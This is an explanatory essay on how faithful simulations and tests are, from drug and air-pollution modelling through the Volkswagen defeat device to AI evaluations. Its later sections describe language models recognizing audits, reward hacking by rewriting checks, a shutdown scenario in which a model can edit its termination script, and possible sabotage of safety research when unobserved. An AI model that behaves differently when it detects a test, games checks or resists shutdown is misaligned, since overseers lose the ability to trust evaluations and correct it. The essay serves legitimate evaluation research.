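The twofold rule can also be too strict, because the observed value may itself be wrong. Abduljalil, Cain and colleagues (2014), in *Deciding on Success Criteria for Predictability of Pharmacokinetic Parameters*, collected results for 17 drugs from more than 200 clinical studies and checked how well one study of a drug "predicted" another. They concluded that the rule is sometimes unreasonable when the observed value comes from a small study, and proposed basing the limits on the variation in the data. *Towards best use and regulatory acceptance* reports a similar finding by researchers at the US Environmental Protection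 Agency. Repeated measurements in living subjects agreed within a factor of two only about 80% of the time. A model that predicted as well as a repeat experiment would therefore fail the twofold rule about one time in five.

European regulators have begun to look beyond pass rates. At a workshop in October 2025, Pieter Colin of the EMA explained that the standard measures are not enough to approve a whole modelling platform, because they don't account for differences in the quantity and quality of the data behind each comparison or let the acceptable uncertainty depend on the question (EMA, 2026). Colin and the makers of Simcyp, a widely used platform, fitted a statistical model to all of its drug interaction predictions together, which separated consistent bias from scatter. The model showed substantial differences between interactions in which one drug competes with another for an enzyme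 and those in which it disables the enzyme. Unlike a pass rate, these estimates can be included in the uncertainty of the next prediction.

### The factor of two in air-pollution modelling

Air-pollution modellers apply the same factor of two but count how often a model's predictions fall within it. Their measure, *FAC2*, is the share of predictions for which 0.5 ≤ *P*/*O* ≤ 2, as in *Evaluation of the eddy diffusivity in a pollutant dispersion model* (2024). If 60 of 100 predicted concentrations are within a factor of two of the measurements, FAC2 is 0.6. The measure is easy to understand, and a few very large errors have little effect on it, but for the same reason it doesn't distinguish a prediction wrong by a factor of 2.1 from one wrong by a factor of 1,000.

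Chang and Hanna (2004), in *Air quality model performance evaluation*, recommend using several measures together because no single one is best. Two of the others are also built from ratios:

MG = exp(average of ln(*O*/*P*))

VG = exp(average of (ln(*O*/*P*))²)

MG, the geometric mean bias, is the reciprocal of the AFE, so a value above 1 means the model underpredicts. VG, the geometric variance, measures scatter and gives large errors much more weight because it squares the logs. VG is 1.6 for a model that is always wrong by a factor of two and about 200 for one that is always wrong by a factor of ten.

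Hanna and colleagues report that in high-quality field experiments, acceptable models typically reach a FAC2 above 0.5, an MG between 0.7 and 1.3, and a VG below 1.6. They add that these are "not firm guidelines". The values come from long experience of what models achieve, and a town deciding whether to evacuate a school may need a more accurate one. Standards for cities are looser. *Atmospheric boundary layer over urban roughness* (2025), which compares a detailed simulation of urban airflow with measurements, treats a FAC2 of 0.3 as acceptable, so a simulation can pass even if 70% of its predictions are off by more than a factor of two. The simulation in that paper scored above 0.7 near the ground and above 0.9 higher up.

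In Salt Lake City, the one-line formula had a VG of 2.40 and HPAC 2.94. Only one of the six models, a fairly simple one with a VG of 1.55, met the guideline of 1.6. A British model called UDM had a VG of 17.6, even though HPAC itself uses UDM for the first two kilometres. The two runs used winds from different weather stations, and UDM on its own also had to cover the more distant monitors. HPAC's wind data came from a station that an earlier study had found to give the best results for this experiment. The ratio therefore reflected the model's inputs and the choices of the people running it as well as the model itself. The similar scores of HPAC and the formula are evidence that a simple model can predict well, but weak evidence about which of the two would do better in another city.

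The modellers also had to choose which prediction to grade. Hanna and colleagues compared the highest concentration on each arc of monitors, wherever on the arc it occurred, so a model could predict gas in the wrong street and still get a perfect ratio. For emergency planners, who need to know which streets to clear, Hanna and colleagues mention other measures that compare predicted and actual danger areas. The *Standard Guide for Statistical Evaluation of Atmospheric Dispersion Model Performance* warns that people have sometimes, knowingly or not, tested models on things the models were never meant to describe. A tester who measures fidelity by prediction still has to state the model's intended use in order to decide which predictions have to be right.

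### What a good ratio can hide

A ratio does not measure how much harm is at stake. An error of 2.5× could mean 30 wrong refunds in 100,000 conversations instead of the predicted 12, or 30 in 100 instead of 12. A shop with 10,000 conversations a month would make about two unexpected wrong refunds in the first case and 1,800 in the second. Philosophers of medicine have debated a related question, whether doctors should describe a treatment's effect as a proportional reduction in risk or as a reduction in percentage points. Stegenga argues, against criticism from Hoefer and Krauss, that absolute measures, such as percentage points, are better both as evidence and for making decisions.

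Defenders of ratios can accept this argument about treatments, because they use the ratio to grade a forecast, not to describe the harm. The expected cost of wrong refunds is the rate times the number of conversations times the cost of each refund, so if the forecast rate is too low by a factor of 2.5, the forecast cost is too. A manager with a forecast of 12 per 100,000 who knows that past forecasts were off by up to 2.5× can budget for 30 per 100,000. This reply works only if people report the rate with the ratio, and it doesn't justify using one pass mark for every harm. A twofold error may be tolerable in forecasting late parcels but not fatal drug interactions. EMA's guideline accordingly calls for more thorough evaluation when a decision depends more heavily on the model.

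The symmetric error also treats overestimates and underestimates alike, though their consequences usually differ. AERMOD, the US Environmental Protection Agency's model, underestimated concentrations in Salt Lake City by an average factor of two or three. For a poisonous gas, underestimates that large could leave people in danger, while equally large overestimates would cause needless evacuations. The remedy is to report the error's direction, using *P*/*O* or the AFE, as well as its size, and to set a stricter limit on the more dangerous side. Hanna and colleagues note that evaluators can give different weights to false alarms and missed dangers. European rules on car exhaust cap only how far emissions on the road may exceed the laboratory limit.

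A more serious problem is that a forecast can be right because two errors cancel. Suppose the mock shop's customers are so polite that they halve the rate of wrong refunds, while its refund software times out so often that it doubles the rate. The two ratios multiply to 1 (0.5 × 2), so the forecast is exactly right. If engineers then change the mock software to match the reliable real system, the forecast drops to half the true rate, and the mock shop's fidelity, as measured by prediction, falls even though the shop has become more realistic.

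Testers can check whether errors cancel by measuring each one separately. Williams and colleagues forecast a new model's behaviour by having it continue old conversations. After release, they also had it continue conversations from its own deployment. They compared those results with its real behaviour to measure the error from the simulated surroundings, and with the original forecast to measure the error from using old conversations. They note that the two errors can point in opposite directions and partly cancel. The shop manager could do something similar by running the agent in the mock software with requests from real customers. But Williams and colleagues could separate the errors only after the model was in use, when the forecast was no longer needed.

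Before release, a tester can ask for correct predictions under many different conditions, since errors that cancel in an ordinary week are less likely to also cancel during a sale, a recall and a software failure. The predictions must also be tested against data that the modellers did not use to build the simulation. PBPK modellers often adjust parameters until the output fits clinical results, and a good ratio on those results shows only that the adjustment worked. In its guideline, EMA asks companies to show that a model reproduces what is already known about a drug, but also to justify why the numbers they put in are biologically plausible. The second request brings back some of the resemblance view. The regulator wants a reason to expect that a model that was right about healthy adults will also be right about children, and past ratios don't provide one.

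## The view that the system under test must be unable to tell the difference

Past ratios are no guide when the system under test behaves differently because someone is testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected an emissions test and switched the exhaust controls fully on only during the test, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

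In an emissions laboratory, the car stands still with its driven wheels on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The main American schedule, FTP-75, begins with a cold engine. The laboratory also controls the air temperature and the resistance of the rollers. These controls make the results repeatable but also make the test easy for software to recognize. The EPA's September 2015 notice of violation listed the signals that Volkswagen's software used to detect the test, including the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running.

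Measurements on the road had revealed the discrepancy a year earlier. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on five Californian routes, through cities, along a highway and up and down a mountain. They measured nitrogen oxides, for which the limit was 0.07 grams per mile. A state laboratory also tested two of the cars on rollers. As multiples of the limit, the results were:

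| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 15 to 35 |
| B | 0.4 | 5 to 20 |
| C | not tested | 1 or less, but about 10 on the mountain |

Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers. The university that ran the road tests identified the two worst cars as Volkswagens in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015).

The laboratory result underestimated car A's emissions on the road by a factor of about 30 to 70. The laboratory test's cold start can't explain this, because a cold engine normally emits more nitrogen oxides and the road tests began with warm engines. A scan for fault codes had found nothing wrong with any of the cars. On a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, car B averaged six times the limit but stayed below it on flat stretches under cruise control.

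All three cars had certificates for the same limit. The certificate predicted car C's performance fairly well on most routes but was useless for car A, so how well a test predicts can depend on what is being tested as well as on the test. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to these three cars, which are a tiny sample.

The case for indistinguishability doesn't depend on the sample, though. Turning the steering wheel has almost no effect on an ordinary car's exhaust, so a tester who wanted resemblance only in the features relevant to exhaust would have ignored it. But Volkswagen's software used steering to help detect the test and changed the car's emissions accordingly. A tester who compared predicted and actual emissions would have discovered the error, but only after the cars were on the road. When a system can react to being tested, any remaining difference between the test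 and real use, however harmless otherwise, can cause a large error. Testers can't list all such differences in advance, so on this view they have to leave the system nothing by which to recognize the test.

### Ratios in European exhaust rules

Cars can also pollute more on the road without detecting that they are being tested. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2017), which commissioned the Californian road tests, reported that light diesel vehicles certified in laboratories emitted on average 2.3 times the limit in the real world. One innocent cause is that some exhaust-cleaning systems work poorly in slow city traffic, when the exhaust is too cool. A high ratio is therefore a reason to look for cheating, but not proof of it.

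In 2017 European regulators added a road test with portable instruments. As DieselNet's *EU: Cars and Light Trucks* explains, a car passes if

road emissions ≤ conformity factor × legal limit

The *conformity factor* for nitrogen oxides started at 2.1, so a car could emit just over twice the limit on the road, and later fell to 1.43. Since a revision adopted in 2022, the factors have been 1.10 for nitrogen oxides and 1.34 for the number of particles. Regulators now define the excess over 1 as an allowance for error in the portable instruments. ADAC (2025), the German motoring club, reports that the factors stay the same under Euro 7, the standard that has applied to new types of car since 29 November 2026. The limit for nitrogen oxides is 80 milligrams per kilometre for diesel cars, so a new type can pass with a road measurement of up to 88.

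The conformity factor compares a car's road emissions with the legal limit, not with its laboratory result, so it doesn't measure how closely the laboratory test matches real driving. A diesel car that emits 20 milligrams per kilometre in the laboratory and 80 on the road complies, even though the laboratory result was too low by a factor of four.

Catching software that recognizes tests requires a different check. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1706* (European Commission, 2025) directs the authorities that screen cars already on the market to look for cars that detect test conditions and change their emissions control in ways the manufacturer did not document. It recommends a variety of testing approaches and calls for comparing the results with special thresholds instead of the ordinary limits.

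### Schruben's test

Simulation experts proposed indistinguishability as a standard decades before the Volkswagen scandal. In *Establishing the Credibility of Simulations* (1980), Lee Schruben adapted Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by their written answers. In Schruben's version, people who know the real system try to sort a mixture of real and simulated reports in the same format. If they succeed, they explain how they did it so that the modellers can improve the simulation. If they fail, the simulation may still have faults that this test didn't reveal.

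Suppose an experienced shop manager receives ten daily reports and knows that five are from the mock shop. There are 252 ways to pick five reports out of ten, so someone who guesses has a 0.4% chance of sorting them all correctly. But they have about a 10% chance of picking at least four of the five mock reports. With so few reports, even a manager who has spotted a real flaw may not do clearly better than chance.

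The Volkswagen case shows that a test's realism also depends on who or what is judging it. An engineer who read the laboratory's exhaust figures might have found them plausible for a clean diesel car, but the car's software used information from the steering wheel to detect the test. If a system can react to being tested, the relevant question is whether the system itself can distinguish the test from real use with the information it has.

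### Three measures for language models

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect tests, whereas a language model can pick up the ability in training, for example from text about how people test AI. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* argues that, without countermeasures, this ability compromises the conclusions people draw from evaluations. The countermeasures it considers include making tests more like deployment, limiting what models learn about evaluations in training, and suppressing the awareness itself. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri runs simulated audits, each staged by a model called the "auditor". The company's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that a model may act more cautiously in a test than in real use, which would make it look safer than it is.

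The simplest measure is how often the tested model mentions in its reasoning or replies that it might be in a test. This is close to a lower bound on recognition, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Testers may also be unable to read the reasoning, as in one set of audits where GPT-5 never mentioned being tested. The bound isn't strict, because a model may raise the possibility of a test and then carry on as if the situation were real.

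Testers can instead show a model a complete transcript and ask whether it came from a test. This can reveal recognition that the model did not state. But the question may prompt the model to suspect a test, and the complete transcript may include a clue that appeared only after the model had acted. The result is closer to an upper bound on what the model would notice unprompted. It is also hard to interpret without real transcripts for comparison, because a model that labels 90% of both tests and real conversations as tests has shown no ability to tell them apart.

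The third measure, the *realism win rate*, builds in this comparison. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, give a judge, itself a language model, one test transcript and one real transcript. They tell the judge that one is a test and ask it to rank the two by realism. They then repeat this with the same test transcript and other real ones:

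win rate = (pairs in which the judge takes the test for the real one) / (all pairs)

This is Schruben's test with a language model as the expert. A win rate of 50% is parity, and 0% means the judge always identifies the test. If the judge recognizes the test in a share *k* of the pairs and guesses in the rest, the win rate is (1 − *k*)/2. A win rate of 10% would then mean that it recognized the test in 80% of pairs. Rates well above 50% are no better than parity, because a judge that reliably mislabels the two can still tell them apart.

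The judge gets more help than a model mid-task, which has no real transcript for comparison and isn't told that a test is under way. A low win rate may therefore overstate how often the tested model would recognize the test unprompted. But the win rate isn't a strict upper bound on recognition, since the tested model may be better than the judge at spotting tests, and a judge could deliberately give wrong answers. The win rate also doesn't measure whether recognition changes the model's behavior. Ahlqvist and colleagues later adopted the win rate because it can capture recognition that a model does not state.

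### Realistic surroundings, suspicious tasks

A model may suspect a test because the simulated software returns odd results or because the situation is far-fetched. *Environment realism* is how lifelike the surroundings are, and *task realism* is how plausible the situation is. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

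They wanted to know whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. They built a more realistic version of Petri by intercepting the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to Anthropic's servers and copying Claude Code's tools and context management. To test the environment alone, they summarized what the institute's staff had asked for in real Claude Code sessions and had Petri simulate sessions with the same ordinary tasks. Any remaining difference between the real and simulated sessions should then come mainly from the environment.

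When Claude models were shown a real and a simulated session side by side, most did worse than chance at identifying the simulated one. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Even that figure may overstate how easy it was to tell the environments apart. The real sessions all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated sessions it had produced itself, so it might have noticed a difference between models rather than between environments.

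The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognize. Despite the improved surroundings, all the judging models still rated them as more test-like than real sessions. The models' explanations often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject. Sonnet 4.5 considered the new version less test-like than the original Petri 74% of the time. Without prompting, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases when it answered directly and 17.1% when it reasoned first. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%.

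Souly and colleagues found no sabotage in their tests, but they acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident nobody will catch it. They also expect more capable models to recognize these tests more easily. They think some suspicion may be unavoidable, because models probably do not yet work in many dangerous situations.

They add an argument that weakens the demand for indistinguishability. If the same tasks occur in deployment, they will arouse similar suspicion there, and the test will still represent deployment reasonably well. Some algebra makes this more precise. Let *q* be the share of conversations in which an agent suspects a test, *a* its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects one, and *b* its rate when it doesn't. Its overall rate is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*. If only *q* differs between testing (*q*<sub>t</sub>) and real use (*q*<sub>r</sub>), then

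test rate − real rate = (*q*<sub>t</sub> − *q*<sub>r</sub>)(*a* − *b*)

Suppose the shop's agent breaks the refund policy in 1% of conversations when it suspects a test and 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80% of mock conversations and 10% of real ones, it will break the policy in 2.8% of mock conversations and 9.1% of real ones, so the test understates the real rate by a factor of 3.25. The two rates will match if the agent is equally suspicious in both settings, or if suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour. The test can therefore be accurate even if the agent sometimes suspects it is being tested. But an agent that behaves well only because it often mistakes real customers for testers may stop behaving well once it learns to tell them apart.

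### Giving the auditor real materials

Kissane and colleagues tried to make the surroundings more realistic by giving Petri's auditor a library of real system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), tool definitions and software projects, which it would otherwise have to invent. The experiment used five scenarios about *reward hacking*, which means achieving the measured goal without doing the intended work. In each, a user asks a coding agent to fix some code so that it passes an automated check and tells it not to change the check. The check contains a condition that no honest fix can satisfy, and an agent that rewrites the check counts as having hacked the reward.

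Sonnet 4.5 served as auditor, tested model and judge. Kissane and colleagues ran ten audits of each of five scenarios with each version of Petri, and the judge compared every audit with 25 real transcripts from Kissane's use of Claude Code. The audits' average win rate against the real transcripts was 4.6% with the standard auditor and rose to 32.8% when the auditor had real prompts, tools and code. If the judge guessed whenever it did not recognize the test, these rates imply that it recognized about 91% of the tests with the standard auditor and 34% with the real materials.

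The library also worked better than having a separate model block the auditor's implausible actions and send them back for rewriting. Prompts and tools helped even without the software projects, and projects less closely related to the scenario were only slightly less effective. For one scenario, Kissane and colleagues analysed the reasons the judge gave when it correctly identified the test. With the library, the judge cited a "too clean" transcript much less often, and unrealistic users or artificial pressure less often. It cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had a more complicated world to keep track of.

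Three ordinary programming tasks, which contained little to arouse suspicion, tested the realism of the surroundings. The library consistently raised the win rate on these tasks too. It helped little in conversations that tested whether a model flatters its users. The auditor's own messages became hardly more convincing, even when it had examples of real users' messages to imitate.

As in the sabotage tests, the task was the main giveaway in a scenario about shutdown, and adding real materials helped little. The tested model, Claude Sonnet 4, controlled a computer and was working through simple coding tasks when an alert announced that a script would soon terminate it and install a successor. The model could edit the script. Even with the library, the win rate was near 0%. Kissane and colleagues then rewrote the scenario to give the model a long research project and, partway through, put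 the alert at the end of an ordinary tool result. The rewrite raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the library raised it only to 19.3%.

The more realistic reward-hacking audits did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 hacked. The formula above predicts this result if the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test (*a* = *b*). But at a win rate of 32.8%, many tests are still recognizable, and Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is more than 99% confident about which situation it is in. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for reward hacking, hacked slightly more in the realistic audits, but the margins of error were wide. The experiment shows that real materials make these audits harder to spot, but it doesn't establish that the original audits gave misleading results.

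### How far to trust the win rate

Kissane and colleagues checked the win rate against the two simpler measures, and the library improved realism on all three. When Sonnet 4.5 rated single transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real), its ratings clustered around a few values, while win rates varied smoothly. A smooth measure is more useful for making small improvements because it can detect progress before the judge's overall verdict changes.

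They also tried hiding one test among many real transcripts, but abandoned this method because long transcripts made it expensive and the judge could find the test by some irrelevant feature. In one case its output mentioned that the test was much longer than the real conversations, although real conversations can be long and tests short. Comparing pairs should reduce this problem, but the judge can still exploit what the real transcripts have in common if they all come from a narrow source.

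The result also depends on the judge. Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 differed greatly in how well they found the tests, while changing the model being tested made little difference to either judge. A tester could therefore raise the win rate just by choosing a weaker judge. A judge used to estimate what a particular model can recognize should be that model or one at least as good at spotting tests.

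The choice of real transcripts matters as much. The 25 coding sessions mostly involved lower-stakes work than a typical audit, so a judge could do well by always picking the more alarming transcript as the test. For the shutdown scenario, Kissane and colleagues used a more varied set of ten coding sessions, ten harmful requests and ten conversations with users in unusual or vulnerable situations. The last two groups came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Both sets are small and cover only a narrow part of real use.

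Kissane and colleagues then had the judge compare real transcripts with one another. Sonnet 4.5 was most likely to mistake harmful requests for tests and least likely to suspect coding sessions. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, showed less of this bias. When Sonnet 4.5 rated transcripts one at a time, it was sometimes highly confident that real coding sessions were tests. When Sonnet 4.5 and a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, wrote new responses to real harmful requests, they mentioned the possibility of a test about 1% of the time.

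A 50% win rate is therefore the wrong target for some scenarios. If real harmful requests win only 20% of their comparisons with a mixed set, a simulated harmful request that also wins 20% is as convincing as a real one. To reach 50%, a tester would have to make the request milder, and might end up testing something else.

Anthropic had a similar problem with *Petri 2.0*. By rewriting scenarios and filtering out implausible actions by the auditor, it reduced stated awareness of being tested in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. But several models also took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. Anthropic's staff read the transcripts and concluded that some models had probably missed the planted opportunities for misbehaviour, because staff had placed them later in the conversation and surrounded them with mundane material to make them less obvious.

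A test can also be impossible to recognize and still give a bad forecast. The win rate compares individual conversations, so it cannot detect errors in how often each kind occurs. Suppose half the mock shop's customers are fraudsters, but only one in a hundred real customers is. Every mock conversation could pass for a real one, and the forecast of wrong refunds would still be much too high. To correct the forecast, the manager needs records of how often real customers attempt fraud. If a situation has never arisen in deployment, there are no such records, and no real transcripts for a judge to compare with the mock ones.

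## The view that no simulation can be shown to be faithful enough

Testers often simulate because the real thing is too dangerous, too expensive or still in the future. For the same reasons, they often lack the real data they need to check the simulation. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) made this point in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, a well-known paper in which they argued that no one can prove a computer model of nature right. They noted that scientists wouldn't need the model if they had complete access to what they were modelling.

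A sceptic argues that in November, when the manager has to decide whether to use the agent, the manager cannot know whether the mock shop's forecast of December's wrong refunds is accurate, even if it turns out to be perfect. Some arguments for this claim are proofs, others generalize from past failures, and others are based on the cost of testing, so they don't all justify the same amount of doubt.

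### Why a good match is not proof

Oreskes and colleagues wrote about models of groundwater and rock chemistry, which scientists were using to predict how contaminants would behave at proposed waste sites, including a nuclear repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Oreskes and colleagues use "verify" in a stronger sense than engineers do, to mean showing that something is true. They argue that this is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where nothing from outside can affect the result.

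Their example is an author who promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but the author has gone out because of a death in the family. The promise was sincere but incomplete. Finding the author at home wouldn't prove it was raining, because the author might have worked through a sunny day. Inferring that a model is right because its predictions came true is the same mistake, since a wrong model could have made the same predictions.

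A groundwater model is open partly because it requires values for how easily water passes through the rock everywhere, and scientists can measure this in only a few places. Drilling more holes closely together may change how the water flows, and scientists would have to dig up the whole region to know the rock perfectly.

Several models can fit incomplete data equally well. Suppose an agent already in use makes one wrong refund in every 1,000 conversations, and two mock shops both reproduce this rate. In one, the agent errs at random. In the other, it errs only when the refund system times out. Timeouts happen in 1% of conversations, and the agent gets 10% of those refunds wrong. If timeouts rise to 5% at Christmas, the first mock shop still predicts one wrong refund in 1,000 conversations, while the second predicts five.

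The argument that a match cannot establish truth proves only that we cannot be certain, and Oreskes and colleagues accept that this applies to every scientific hypothesis. They think agreement with observations can still support a model to some degree, and more so as the observations grow in number and variety. The manager could compare the two mock shops by checking whether the wrong refunds in the real shop followed timeouts. A third explanation might also fit those records, but the manager would have ruled out one explanation that could have caused trouble at Christmas.

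Oreskes and colleagues also criticize how modellers check their work. A common procedure is to adjust the model until it fits half of the data, then test it on the other half. They report that the model usually fits the second half badly and that the modellers then adjust it again, which leaves no unused data to test it on. Unlike the logical argument, this is a generalization about modellers' habits, and a tester can avoid the problem by keeping some data back until the simulation is final.

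### Can a simulation be valid for one use?

Rykiel (1996) found ecologists divided over whether validation was essential or impossible, with some authors holding that models can only be invalidated. Part of this dispute is about what "validation" means. Oreskes and colleagues were attacking definitions like the US Department of Energy's, under which a validated model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". The US Department of Defense's standard is tied to an intended use, so a simulation can meet it without being true in every respect. Ship testers make useful predictions even though they can prove that a model hull in water will not match both the Froude and Reynolds numbers of the full-size ship.

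Oreskes and colleagues anticipated this reply and had two objections. The first is that stating what a model is for doesn't remove the problem of rival models, because several may fit the data even for a single site and a single process. The second is that someone has to decide how accurate the model must be. If modellers can't reach the accuracy a decision requires, they may loosen the requirement until their model passes. Those working on Yucca Mountain called a model adequate if it served to show compliance with federal regulations, which left open whether the regulations were adequate.

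The second objection is a fair warning, because the twofold rule in drug modelling rests largely on custom. But it concerns how people set standards, and a manager can avoid the problem by writing down the largest acceptable error before running the simulation. The first objection is more serious, though mainly for forecasts about unfamiliar conditions. The two mock shops give the same results for any week with an ordinary number of timeouts, so the manager can use either one then without knowing which is right.

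Singh and colleagues make the reply stricter for tests of AI by adding a weakest-link rule for combining different kinds of evidence. Under such a rule, a mock shop with excellent software but no fraudulent customers provides poor support for a claim about fraud. Many engineers would accept that the difficulty is real but not that it cannot be overcome. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argue that engineers can check with high confidence that a program solves its equations correctly, but that validating the equations themselves is the main obstacle to reliable prediction.

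### Forecasts that go wrong later

Sceptics can also point to a review, cited by Oreskes and colleagues, of five cases in which researchers returned to groundwater models years later and compared the forecasts with what had happened. None of the five forecasts was accurate. In such cases, the modellers had usually misunderstood the system or failed to anticipate a change in it, such as a change in climate. Some had fitted their models to short records that didn't cover the range of natural conditions. The review gives good reason to doubt that a model that fits past data will also predict accurately. But five models from one field are too few to support a general rule, and the towing-tank forecast for HMS Greyhound held up well.

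Small errors in the starting data can also grow. An error of 0.1% that doubles every week exceeds 100% after ten weeks. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately would delay this by only about ten weeks. This limit on prediction follows mathematically for any system in which errors grow this way, but whether they do in a particular system is an empirical question.

Even then, the limit applies to some forecasts more than others. Nobody can predict the weather in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Similarly, the manager needs to know how many refunds will go wrong, not which ones. Averages are less helpful for an agent that works for months and keeps notes, because one early mistake may affect everything it does afterwards. A hundred runs of the simulation could produce a hundred different histories, so their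 average may be a poor guide to the one history the real shop will have.

Deployment can also change the world that the simulation copied. Suppose 1% of customers attempt fraud and the agent approves 10% of the attempts, so one conversation in 1,000 ends in a fraudulent refund. If word spreads and the share of customers attempting fraud rises to 5%, the rate rises to five in 1,000, even though the agent still approves 10% of attempts. The manager could add customers who learn from one another to the mock shop, but has no records of how people respond to an agent that nobody has used yet. Releasing the agent to a small group of customers would provide some records, though a trick may spread faster once everyone can use the agent. This is an empirical problem, and its size depends on how much people gain by adapting.

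### Failures too rare to see

A simulation may be perfectly faithful and still fail to reveal a rare problem. If a failure has probability *p* in each conversation and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, this gives:

| Conversations tested | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
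|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 10% |
| 10 million | 63% |
| 30 million | 95% |

A company that tests a million conversations therefore has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If users then hold 100 million conversations a month with the released model, the company should expect about ten failures a month. From a million test conversations without a failure, the company can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about three in a million, which is thirty times the true rate in this example. Any forecast based on a sample of conversations, including OpenAI's forecasts of chatbot misbehaviour, will probably miss failures that occur below a certain rate.

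Clean tests, meaning those that find no failures, are much stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) imagine a coding assistant that is equally likely to be safe or misaligned (having goals its makers don't want). The company runs 1,000 tests and then uses the assistant 10,000 times. If a misaligned assistant would write insecure code in 1% of tasks, 1,000 clean tests reduce the odds that the assistant is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000. But if it would do so in only one task in 10,000, they reduce the probability only from 50% to about 47.5%, and a misaligned assistant would have a 63% chance of writing insecure code at least once in the 10,000 uses.

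Kovařík and colleagues present the 1% calculation as a naive argument for safety, because an AI that reasons strategically and recognizes tests may fail at a different rate in deployment than in tests.

For ordinary failures, testers can often reduce the number of tests they need by making the dangerous conditions more common. Suppose the shop's agent fails only when a product recall coincides with a timeout. If that combination occurs in one conversation in 100,000 and the agent fails in 1% of those cases, the overall failure rate is one in 10 million. A manager who simulates only recalls with timeouts needs about 300 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, compared with about 30 million ordinary ones. The manager can then estimate the overall failure rate by multiplying the rate in the simulation by the real frequency of the combination. But this works only if someone thinks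 of testing the combination. Testers who don't know what triggers the failure would still need about 30 million ordinary conversations for the same chance of seeing it.

Tests of what an AI model can do have a similar asymmetry. Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might succeed with better instructions or more attempts. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that cheap tests risk underestimating models and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

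### Safe tests and dangerous deployments

AI safety researchers argued in 2026 that a test will always be safer than the deployment it simulates, however much a company spends and however carefully it copies the software, users and tasks. Before release, the company doesn't know whether a new model is safe, so it has to limit the harm the model can do during a test. A useful deployment has to let the model affect the world, so the model could also do some harm there.

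The company also can't easily find out whether this difference changes the model's behaviour. To compare the model's behaviour in tests and in deployment, the company has to deploy it first. A second test disguised as deployment can't replace this comparison, because it has to be safe too. Monitoring the model's internal activity for signs that it suspects a test may help, but the company would need deployment data to confirm that the monitoring works. Deployment records from an older model are available, but the new model may behave differently, and people may use it in ways that the older one didn't allow.

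If the company must limit harm in tests and cannot limit it as tightly in deployment, the two must differ, but the model may not be able to detect the difference. The shop's agent sees only a message confirming the refund, and a program can send that message without paying anyone. It is harder to keep the simulation convincing if the agent can check the consequences of its actions, for instance by looking at a bank balance or reading the customer's review a week later.

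The difference can also be small. An agent that only answers questions about opening hours can do little more harm in a real shop than in a mock one. If an agent issues refunds, the manager could cap real refunds at $5 at first and then at $50, so that each stage is only a little more dangerous than the one before. But every increase gives the agent a new opportunity, and good behaviour with a $5 limit is weak evidence of how it would behave with a $50,000 limit.

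### Asking people to spot the test

Researchers have proposed a partial answer that uses a team of trusted experts in place of the untrusted model. The experts would work in two kinds of environment, one that closely resembles the safety test and one where they could run code, submit jobs to a computing cluster and explore the internet, with real power to do damage. They would then try to tell which was which. If they couldn't, a model of roughly human-expert ability might not be able to either.

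Language models may be better than people at drawing conclusions from small clues in text. So the researchers would also label records of the experts' sessions as test or real and train the untrusted model to classify them. This would use the model's skill at interpreting evidence without letting it take any actions.

The exercise is stricter than it needs to be in some ways, because people have clues that a model wouldn't. They notice when a simulated customer replies too quickly, and they may know that a piece of software went out of date after the model's training ended. If they fail despite these advantages, the result is more convincing. The testers could ask the experts to disregard these clues, but people can't easily forget what they have noticed.

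The method's main gap is that the experts choose where to look. A model might investigate something odd in a file in a way that no expert thought of, and the classifier can't make up for this because its only input is what the experts found. The method also isn't meant for models far more capable than human experts, and hiring specialists to explore these environments is expensive. The result would be uncertain too. Even if the experts identified the test in exactly 50 of 100 pairs, their true success rate could plausibly be as high as 60%, which is the rate they would achieve if they recognized a fifth of the tests and guessed the rest.

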